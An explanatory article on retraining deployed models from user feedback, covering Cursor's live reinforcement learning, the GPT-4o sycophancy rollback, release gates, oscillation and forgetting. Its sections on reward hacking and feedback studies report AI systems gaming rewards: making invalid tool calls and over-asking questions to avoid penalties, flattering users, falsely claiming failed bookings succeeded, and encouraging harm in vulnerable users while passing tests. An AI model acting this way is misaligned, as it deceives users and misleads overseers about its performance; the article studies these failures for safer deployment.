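Large recommenders learn from new feedback within minutes, but most language models change only when their developer releases a new version. Developers are cautious partly because an update to a language model can affect anything it writes. In a recommender, a click on a tent mostly changes the vector for that tent. A language model has no separate weights for each topic, so training it on complaints about refunds can also change what it writes about tents.

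Developers update language models in two ways. For a *named release*, they train a candidate model on stored data, test it and announce it. In *live training*, they collect users' reactions to the deployed model, update it within hours, and repeat the process with the updated model.

### Named releases and live training in 2026

Language models are normally updated through named releases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date each change to the models in ChatGPT. In 2026, OpenAI updated Instant, its model for everyday conversation, on 10 February, replaced it with a new version on 3 March, and updated that version on 16 March. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* list another named release, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October. Feedback influences these releases, and OpenAI wrote that the March version of Instant directly reflected what users had said about tone and relevance. Some entries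 record changes only to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. These changes are quick and don't alter the model's weights.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (March 2026) still called training on data prepared in advance the prevailing approach. Some update schedules are faster. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post by a car accessories seller and so a weak source, reports that Elon Musk promised weekly upgrades while the model was in testing.

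Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has the best-documented live training, but it also publishes named releases. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, in a simulated copy of its editor. Musk's SpaceXAI then bought Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. The two companies trained Grok 4.5 together, partly on trillions of tokens that Cursor says recorded real work between developers and AI agents. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer training run on problems that take many hours, and doesn't mention live training. Composer 2.5 was still in service in November 2026, but that doesn't show that Cursor was still training it on live feedback. Other companies may train this way without announcing it.

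### Tab and Composer

Both of Cursor's live systems use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces an answer, the answer gets a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Cursor's Tab model suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025), by RLinf, a team that builds reinforcement learning software, reports that Tab receives over 400 million requests a day. The model's training reward depends on whether the programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion. Cursor reported in 2025 that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

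These two figures nearly cancel out (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but rejected far fewer. If the acceptance rate was 30% to begin with, rejections fell by about 30%. To get this result, the reward has to favor making no suggestion when acceptance is too unlikely. For example, if an accepted suggestion scores 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 and making no suggestion scores 0, a suggestion has a positive expected score only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

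Cursor's Composer is a much larger model that edits files and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights, and runs automated tests. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version. The process doesn't use a drift detector, and the length of each cycle depends on how long these steps take.

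Cursor evaluated the method on Composer 1.5 with an *A/B test*, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions. Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and only a service with heavy traffic could measure them. If one conversation in ten had contained a dissatisfied message, a 3.13% reduction would be about 0.3 percentage points. Detecting that difference would take about 280,000 conversations in each group, by the formula used earlier for the chat assistant's ratings.

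### Why short cycles still need large batches

Short cycles keep the data *on-policy*, meaning that the model being trained is also the one that produced the answers. Reactions to an older model's answers are less useful because the new model would give different ones. If an update makes each token of a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times more likely (1.01⁵⁰⁰). The developer can correct for this by weighting each old answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but then a few answers dominate the average and make it unreliable.

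Training on old feedback can also push a change too far. If an online shop's chat assistant apologises too rarely, customers will reward answers that contain an apology. After one update the assistant may apologise often enough, but training on last week's reactions would still push it to apologise more. Jackson and colleagues mention this risk as a reason to avoid off-policy data.

Fresh data are still noisy, because a live model gives only one answer to each request. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that in a simulation a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. Training can then favour the better attempts. When a live user rejects an edit, the edit may have been bad, the task may have been too hard for any model, or the user may have changed her mind. This noise averages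 out only over a large batch.

The shop from the earlier examples therefore could not copy Cursor's approach. With 200 ratings a day, it would collect about 42 in five hours, while Tab receives around 33 million requests in two hours.

Live training has other drawbacks. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in the same interview that processors sit idle for long periods while they wait for on-policy data. The model also has to be good before live training starts, because people won't use a bad model and give feedback on it. Customers also receive the strange answers that the model produces when it experiments, which in a simulation would only waste a little computing time.

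The interval between updates may have to lengthen. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before the user looks at the result. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would judge finished work. Cassano says Cursor was shortening its cycle while it looked for good training settings, and would later have to extend it for these longer tasks.

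The length of the retraining cycle matters less with other kinds of feedback. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud on the code that programmers eventually wrote. Their system records the code before and after the cursor, then treats what the programmer finally writes between them as the right answer. A second language model trims this answer to a length that the first could reasonably have suggested. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Finished code contains much more information than a yes or no, and it remains a good example regardless of which model was in service when the programmer wrote it. Chat assistants rarely receive this kind of feedback, because most users never write down the answer they should have received.

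### How Composer exploited its reward

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer in which the model could avoid a penalty by not attempting the task properly.

Composer works by calling tools to do things such as read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Training therefore penalized Composer for failing a hard task with valid calls but not for making invalid ones, so it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

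In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Training therefore favoured asking a clarifying question over making a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but the reward favoured asking more of them without limit. The share of responses with an edit fell steeply until Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

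Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training because real users object when a model doesn't help them, but those objections discourage it only if they affect the reward. Users who got a question instead of an edit had good reason to be annoyed, yet stopping the decline in edits required monitoring a separate measure. Operators should therefore track simple facts about the model's behaviour, such as how often it edits, asks questions or refuses, even if none of them is part of the reward.

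### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's worst-known case of training on user feedback was its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users can favour agreeable answers. Since the update combined these changes, the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

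Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests that could have blocked the launch measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

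The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and a model trained to earn better ratings should get them whether or not its answers have improved. The testers had noticed something that the reward didn't measure.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm. The rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours, so some users had the faulty model for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

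### What else ratings can teach a model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test of the same danger at Meta. Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart emoji, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which messages would get a heart, then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in the reward.

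| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The trained versions therefore tended to end conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight, which an operator looking only at hearts would have chosen, sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user whose messages were unclear.

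The test also shows that sparse feedback contains little information. Each version answered a million prompts, but the baseline received only about 1,000 hearts. The moderate version received about 97 more, just enough to be statistically significant.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test whether training on feedback makes a model behave worse. They collected ratings, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle, much as live training does. Within a few rounds, a booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because the simulated customer couldn't see the error and gave a good rating. A chatbot for therapy-like conversations learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted approval.

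Models learned to give harmful answers even when the vulnerable users who rewarded such answers made up only 2% of the simulated users. The models learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves, and behaved properly with everyone else, so average scores look normal. General tests also look normal because their questions lack the cues that trigger the harmful answers. After training, the models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

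The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like conversations, but it improved the test scores, which could give an operator false confidence. When a second language model removed harmful conversations before training, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged customers from making them.

Williams and colleagues found that this can happen when some users reward answers that harm them or that they can't check. They used fairly small models and deliberately made some of their simulated users easy to exploit, so their results don't show how often it would happen in a real service.

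In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied how misreading user feedback affects a model over many updates. A small language model did 30 simulated tasks a day and was retrained every night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased its user. In one version, the program that read users' reactions counted polite thanks as a sign of success even when the attempt had failed, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night. A version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict kept four of five runs near the best achievable level for two weeks. By day 60, its performance had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work, apparently because it had too few training examples, though they were still accurate. In customer-service tasks where the customer couldn't see whether the request had gone through, 80% of the training examples were failures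 that the customer had thanked the model for.

Large services average feedback over many users, so a few polite users would do less damage there than in Kongsilp's runs. The time scale is still a warning, because the method would have passed a two-week trial, yet it failed within two months.

### What can a release gate check in five hours?

Checks before release delay every update, so an operator that updates a model more often has less time to check each version. Even the best tests can't reveal some problems within a short update cycle, because those problems take longer to appear.

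| Time available | What can show |
|---|---|
| Before release | Failed test tasks, slow responses, known reward hacks |
| Hours in service | Rejected suggestions, complaints, sudden changes in how often the model edits or asks |
| Days | Small changes in rare ratings, public criticism, experts' doubts after longer use |
| Weeks | Users who leave, harm from bad advice, slow decline over many updates |

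Meta counts users as having stayed if they are still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. In Han and colleagues' data, users who gave more hearts on the first day were more likely to stay, but that doesn't prove that training a model to earn hearts makes users stay.

After the GPT-4o case, OpenAI promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes to add a trial with volunteers. These checks suit releases that are weeks apart. A five-hour cycle is too short for them, so an operator who trains a live model has to run them alongside the updates.

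The gate should compare each candidate with a fixed older version as well as with the previous one, because small declines can accumulate unnoticed. Suppose each update makes Composer 0.5% less likely to edit. A test against the previous version would not detect so small a change, so every update would pass. After 100 updates, which take three weeks at five hours each, editing would have fallen by 39%. On live traffic, the operator can keep a small group of users on the older version for several weeks and compare them with everyone else. This measures the combined effect of all the updates since that version, whereas a three-day A/B test of a single version would end when that version was 14 updates out of date.

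*Staged release* gives a new model to a small share of users first. Its benefit depends on how the operator expects to find problems. If a new version of the shop's assistant satisfies 70% of customers instead of 80%, detecting the drop takes about 570 ratings, which take 57,000 conversations to collect. That takes three days if all customers use the new version and four weeks if a tenth of them do, so the same number of customers get the worse assistant either way. Staging helps when detection depends on elapsed time rather than the number of ratings. If an employee who reads complaints would notice the problem within two days, releasing to a tenth of customers would affect 4,000 conversations instead of 40,000.

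*Rollback*, the return to an earlier version, limits the damage from problems the gate misses. OpenAI's rollback took 24 hours, so before an emergency happens, an operator should measure how long its own would take. Rollback is simpler after a named release than in live training. If a problem has built up over 100 updates, the previous version is nearly as bad as the current one, and the feedback collected during those updates comes from faulty models. The operator then has to return to a version from several weeks earlier or, as Cursor did with Composer's questions, correct the reward and let further training undo the damage.

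Rollback can be event-triggered even when updates aren't. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The update was meant only to improve the length of answers. A trigger is easier to justify for rollback than for retraining because the old model already exists and its behaviour is known. If the alarm is false, the operator loses a small improvement for a few days, while a missed alarm leaves every user with the faulty model.

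## When do updates make a model oscillate?

Repeated updates can make a model swing back and forth instead of settling. The shop's chat assistant, for example, may apologise too rarely, then too often, then too rarely again. This can happen because the feedback describes an older version of the model, because users react to the model's outputs, or because side effects of the last update trigger another one. Waiting longer between updates fixes the problem of old feedback but may not fix the other two.

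### Correcting on old feedback

Suppose customers are happiest when the assistant apologises in 50% of its replies to complaints, and it now does so in 30%. Each update removes a fraction k of the error from L updates ago:

next error = current error − k × (error L updates ago)

If L is 0, the feedback concerns the current model, and one update with k = 1 fixes the problem. If L is 1, feedback on each version arrives only after the shop has released the next one. The table shows the percentage of replies with an apology for L = 1. The first update changes nothing because no feedback has arrived yet.

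| k | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 53 | 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 30 | 30 | 54 | 78 | 73 | 40 | 12 | 24 |

With k = 1, the assistant reaches the right share at the second update. But the feedback at that point is still about a version that apologised in 30% of replies, so the third update adds another 20 points. The pattern repeats every six updates and never settles. With k = 1.2, the swings grow.

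Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived the exact limit. The error dies out only if

k < 2 sin(π/(4L + 2))

which is 2 for L = 0, 1 for L = 1 and 0.618 for L = 2. They were studying neural networks that train on many machines at once, where each machine computes its correction from weights that the others have since changed, but the recursion is the same. For long delays, the largest safe correction is roughly inversely proportional to the delay. An image classifier behaved as the formula predicts when they added delays to its training. They also found that momentum, a common technique that carries part of each correction over into the next, lowers the limit further.

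Avoiding any overshoot takes much smaller corrections than settling eventually does. In the table, 0.25 is the largest k that never passes 50%. *Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Staleness* (2024) gives both limits for a continuous-time version of the problem, and the limit for avoiding oscillation is about 4.3 times stricter than the limit for settling eventually.

L measures the feedback delay in updates rather than days. If the shop learns from purchases that take three days to come in, nightly updates mean L = 3 and a limit of 0.445. Weekly updates mean L = 0 and a limit of 2, because some feedback on the current model has arrived before the next update. Updating more often without making each correction smaller can therefore make a stable process unstable. Triggers carry a similar risk because they bunch updates together. A shop that updates once a week on average may update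 on three successive nights after a large error, when the feedback is most out of date. A minimum interval between updates that is longer than the feedback delay prevents this.

Late feedback causes oscillation only when it means the model should do more or less of something than the version that received it, such as a thumbs down for a missing apology. Feedback that contains the right answer, such as programmers' finished code, may be out of date but doesn't cause overshooting.

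Swings can't grow forever, because rates such as the share of an assistant's replies that contain an apology can't exceed 100%. They tend to settle into a cycle of fixed size. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves something similar for institutions that respond late to people who adapt to them. Beyond a critical delay, the system leaves its steady state and enters a lasting cycle, which is small just past that point and larger at longer delays.

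### Users who respond to the model

A model can also oscillate when all feedback is immediate. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When predictions are performative, each retraining changes the data for the next. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

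Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated full retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can move when the model's weights move by one unit. It measures how strongly users respond.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when an example or the weights change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss around its minimum. If γ is high, the data pin down the best weights firmly, and a shift in the data moves them only a little.

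Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. At 0.5, ten retrainings reduce it to a thousandth.

A single number is enough to show what happens beyond the limit. Suppose the shop opens a counter where customers collect their orders, and its website displays a predicted waiting time. A short predicted wait attracts more customers, which makes the actual wait longer:

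actual wait = 22 − 1.2 × displayed wait

The stable prediction is 10 minutes, because displaying 10 produces a wait of 22 − 1.2 × 10 = 10 minutes. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the condition is ε < 1, which the response of 1.2 violates. If the website starts at 11 minutes, customers actually wait 8.8 minutes. The retrained model displays 8.8, and the wait becomes 11.4. Further retrainings give waits of 8.3, 12.1 and 7.5 minutes. The error changes sign and grows by a fifth each time, until the display jumps between 0 and 22 minutes.

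The shop can stop this by moving only a fraction s of the way to the newly fitted value. Each update then multiplies the error by 1 − 2.2s, so the error shrinks if s is below 2/2.2, or about 0.91. With s = 0.5, the display goes from 11 to 9.9 to 10.01. If the waiting times used for training are one update old, the limit on s falls to about 0.83.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a different remedy, a penalty δ on large predictions. Retraining converges if the response, ignoring its sign, is below 1 + δ, so the counter needs a δ above 0.2. But the penalty changes where the model settles. With δ = 0.3, the website would display 8.8 minutes while customers waited 11.4. Hardt shows how to undo this distortion and how to find the stable model from two retrainings. At the counter, the display changed by −2.2 minutes and then by +2.64. The second change divided by the first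 is the response, −1.2, and the shop can use it to calculate that 10 minutes is stable. The result is exact only if nothing else changes in the meantime and noise is negligible.

Damping works here because the response is self-negating. If a higher prediction instead raised the outcome by 1.2 times the increase in the prediction, the error would keep its sign and grow, and smaller steps would only slow the growth. Hardt gives traffic forecasts as an example of self-negating predictions, because drivers crowd onto the recommended route, and recommendations as an example of self-fulfilling ones, because users click on what the model ranks highly. Strong feedback should therefore make a typical recommender drift in one direction.

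The limit of 1 is a worst case. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit model while applicants adjust details such as their number of credit lines. The starting data came from 18,357 real people, but the researchers chose how applicants respond. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly, but a version of the simulation with two features kept oscillating when they responded strongly. The theorem covered only the lowest sensitivity in the main simulation, 0.01. An adapted simulation in Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, still converged at a sensitivity of 25.

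### Decisions with a cutoff

The theorem also requires that a small change in the model has only a small effect on users, which often isn't true. Suppose the shop discounts tents whenever the predicted chance of a purchase is 50% or less. Everyone who gets the discount buys, and nobody else does. If the model predicts 0, the shop offers the discount, everyone buys, and the retrained model predicts 1. The discount then ends, nobody buys, and the next model predicts 0 again. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematical example to show that a stable model may not exist.

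*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points to a real jump of this kind in Wisconsin's public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff were much more likely to graduate. Schools often use such cutoffs to decide who gets help.

Their solution is to require stability only from a random mixture of all the learner's successive models, since the latest model alone may never settle. They proved that this mixture is stable, however users respond, if the learner's average regret falls to zero. The shop can get most of the benefit by training on all its data instead of only the latest batch. Its predictions then go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57, with shrinking swings. But the discount still switches on and off at almost every update. By the hundredth update, a new batch moves the prediction by only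 about 1%, so the model would follow real concept drift very slowly.

Finding a stable mixture this way can take many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to the order of d·log(1/tolerance) for a model with d weights. With ten weights and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 50 deployments, ignoring constants, compared with about 10,000 under the general bound in Farina and Perdomo's earlier paper. For a network with 11 million weights, the new bound is too large to be useful in practice.

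### Deploying after every step or waiting

Training on new data affects users only once the operator deploys the result. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares deploying after every training example with taking many training steps between deployments. Both methods converge under the same condition, εβ/γ < 1. Deploying after every example takes on the order of 10,000 examples and 10,000 deployments to bring the expected squared distance from the stable model down to 0.0001. Waiting longer and longer between deployments can cut the number of deployments to about 100, but it takes about a million examples.

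In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, deploying every time worked better when users responded weakly, and waiting worked better when they responded strongly. In one simulation, the model estimated an average that rose with its own estimate, so the feedback was self-fulfilling. At the collection counter the advice reverses. Waiting makes each deployment close to a full retraining, which diverges there, while a small step after each customer has the same effect as damping. An operator therefore needs to know the direction of the response as well as its strength. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also proved that beyond the limit no choice of step sizes guarantees convergence in general, so the counter is an exception.

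Users may also respond gradually. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, the outcome depends on both the previous outcome and the prediction, each with weight ε. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the previous outcome, so the two weights add up and the process converges only if ε is below 0.5. If the outcome depended on the prediction alone, ε would only need to be below 1. They also simulated loan applicants in three groups, two of which learned about each new model one or two rounds late. At the two lower sensitivities, retraining every third round, once all groups had caught up, needed fewer retrainings than retraining every round. Retraining every third round took more time in every setting they tried.

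Several models may also influence the same outcome. In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) give the example of hedge funds whose price forecasts move the market. They proved that small enough steps lead to a stable state, but that for any fixed step size, a large enough combined influence can produce chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths. The same can happen with one very influential model. At the counter, suppose three apps display a prediction and each affects the wait as strongly as the website did. Moving halfway at each update, which was safe for one model, now multiplies the error by −1.3. The apps would have to keep s below 0.43, and no app's developers could calculate that limit from their own settings alone.

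### Triggers that fire on their own updates

An update can disturb the metric that the trigger monitors. Suppose the shop's click rate is normally 4%, and its trigger fires when the rate is 0.2 points below normal. Each new recommender rearranges the home page, which lowers the rate by 0.3 points for two days while visitors get used to it. After one justified update, the trigger fires again the next day, and the new model causes another dip. The shop keeps retraining although nothing outside the system has changed, much as in Zeno behaviour.

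Control engineers have standard ways to stop this. A *dead zone* is a range of deviations that the trigger ignores. With *separate on and off limits*, also called hysteresis, a trigger that has fired can't fire again until the measurement has recovered past a second limit. A thermostat works this way when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Both would work for the shop, as would a minimum interval, each at a different cost in lag:

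| Safeguard | Why the dip doesn't start an update | Cost in lag |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone of 0.4 points | The dip is only 0.3 points | The trigger catches a slow fall of 0.05 points a day after eight days instead of four, and never catches a lasting fall of 0.3 |
| On at 0.2 points below normal, ready again at 0.1 | The trigger stays off until the dip is over | None for the first fall, but no limit for a second one that comes before the rate has recovered |
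| Minimum interval of three days | The dip ends before the trigger may fire | Up to three days for a change just after an update |

The minimum interval has the smallest drawback of these options if the operator knows how long the dip lasts. With updates about every two weeks, it delays the response to a change at a random time by only about eight hours on average. But if the dip lasts longer than the interval, the trigger fires every three days indefinitely. Separate limits don't require the operator to know the duration, but they need a backstop, such as a maximum age for the model, because the trigger stays off if an update fails to restore the click rate. The gap between the two limits also has to be wider than the measurement noise, or a chance rise in the click rate will switch the trigger back on.

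The shop can avoid most of this lag by keeping a small, random group of visitors on the old model for a few days after each update. If the click rate falls in both groups, something other than the model has changed and retraining may help. If it falls only among visitors who see the new model, either they are still getting used to it or it is worse, and the shop should wait or roll back. Since visitors may need time to adjust, a shop that resets its normal click rate after each update should measure the new rate once the dip is over.

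### Oscillation and drift in recommenders

Simulated recommenders mostly drift or settle rather than oscillate. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), a simulated online shop periodically retrains its recommender on purchases. Individual customers buy a wider range of products, while total demand concentrates on a few items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) instead finds that when users follow recommendations at a constant rate, the range of items each one consumes keeps narrowing as retraining continues. This happened with every recommender and dataset tested. The two results disagree about individual users, but both show steady movement in one direction.

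Other simulated loops settle into an undesirable state. In a case study in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), users whom the recommender serves badly leave and new ones replace them, until one of two groups stabilizes at only 8.9% of users. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a platform that periodically tries other content still converges to a single recommendation. These models can't show how common such outcomes are, because their designers chose how users behave.

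Hardt's theory gives more reason for optimism about popular items. Suppose 90% of a product's clicks come from its position on the page and 10% from its quality. If only the ranking matters and the operator rescales the predictions after each retraining, the influence of the initial ranking shrinks by about a tenth each time, and the products end up ranked by quality. But the proof assumes that every product is still shown sometimes and that the operator measures average responses exactly. A shop that shows only its top ten products meets neither condition, because the others are never shown and so get no clicks to measure.

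Field evidence is scarce. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a live platform in which an intervention gave the recommender fresh, informative data that it used to correct mistaken estimates of what users liked. This supports the idea that a deployed model's updates respond to changes in user behaviour that the platform itself causes, but the result was a correction rather than an oscillation. Composer's edit rate also drifted in only one direction, downward.

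None of these studies documents sustained oscillation in a deployed model, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* notes that researchers have little access to companies' data and can usually observe a platform only for a short time. A cycle caused by late feedback lasts about 4L + 2 updates, which is ten weeks with weekly updates and L = 2. A researcher who watched for a month would see what looks like steady drift.

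Operators can check for oscillation by running each past model on the same set of inputs and comparing how the outputs changed from one update to the next. Changes that keep reversing suggest that users are reacting against the model or that each correction is too large. Steady change in one direction suggests drift, but it could also be part of an oscillation whose full cycle is longer than the record.

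## What does repeated updating do to earlier learning?

Running past models on the same inputs as the current one can reveal answers that got worse unintentionally. *Continual learning* is the study of how a model can keep learning from new data without losing what it learned from old data. Training on new data can damage existing skills, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. After many updates, a network can also become worse at learning anything new, which they call *loss of plasticity*. Some forgetting is useful. For example, an online shop's chat assistant should stop quoting last year's prices, but it should still remember how refunds work.

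### How new data overwrites old skills

For each weight, training calculates the *gradient*, which is how much a small change in that weight would change the error on the current examples. It then moves the weight in the direction that lowers that error. If the old examples are no longer in the training data, nothing stops this move from raising the error on them.

Suppose a model predicts delivery times by adding a number for the product to a number for the country. Tents take ten days to reach Norway, and the model has learned 5 for tents and 5 for Norway. The shop then starts selling boots, which take nine days to get there. The number for boots is still 0, so the model predicts five days. Training on boots alone raises the boot and Norway numbers by 2 each. The prediction for boots is now correct, at 2 + 7 = 9, but the higher Norway number raises the prediction for tents to 5 + 7 = 12.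 If the shop instead trains on both products together, the numbers settle at about 3.7 for tents, 6.3 for Norway and 2.7 for boots, and both predictions are correct.

A language model shares nearly all its weights among topics, so an update can damage earlier learning on any topic, and average scores can hide the damage. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six language models further on web pages newer than their original data. Average accuracy on 13 standard tests stayed within one percentage point for every model, and five of the six got better at questions about older news. But on true-or-false questions about older news, the model that improved most went from wrong to right on 26% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9%. Across 191 comparisons, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each additional one they gained. Some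 of these changes were probably due to guessing, but a release gate should still count newly wrong answers separately, because users have learned to trust the model on those questions.

The good averages also depended on repetition in the data. Well over half of the web addresses had appeared in earlier crawls, so the models kept training on old material. A shop that trained its assistant only on this week's complaints would not have that protection against forgetting.

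A model may retain a skill that no longer appears in its answers. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar, then continued on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the missing rules, but they could still interpret them until training had gone on for orders of magnitude longer. The time until the models stopped producing the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, while the time until they could no longer interpret them was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the steps needed to change the model's behaviour but quadruples the steps before the knowledge fades. A model trained on two languages and then on one showed a similar delay.

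### Many small updates or a few large ones?

Training on data one chunk at a time causes forgetting even if the kind of data doesn't change. Lee and Storkey (2023), in *Chunking*, trained a network to recognise 100 kinds of object in 50,000 photographs. It got about 73% right when it trained on all of them at once, but about 45% when it trained on chunks of 1,000 and never went back to earlier ones. After each chunk, the network was perfect on the photographs it had just seen, but this advantage soon vanished as it trained on later chunks. In another test, splitting the data into ten chunks lowered accuracy from 74% to 63%. Also giving each chunk different kinds of object lowered it to 53%.

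Frequent updates don't always do harm. The network was trained on each chunk 50 times, which fitted it very closely to a small sample. A recommender that takes one small step per click fits its data much less closely, and in Dasari's simulations a linear learner did well with an incremental update after every example. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting up to a point, though training then needs proportionally more steps. The danger is in fitting a narrow sample too closely, and an operator who makes many updates has more chances to do so.

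Lee and Storkey also saved the weights after every chunk and tested a model that used their average. At the smallest chunk size, this raised accuracy on the 100 kinds of object by eight points with hardly any extra computation. This gain may not carry over to language models, since *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging an old and a new model failed to reduce forgetting.

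### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

How much a language model forgets also depends on the source of the answers it trains on. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to copy answers it is given, while on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on answers it generates itself. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points.

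| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |

Fine-tuning sometimes taught the new task better, but it did more damage in every case.

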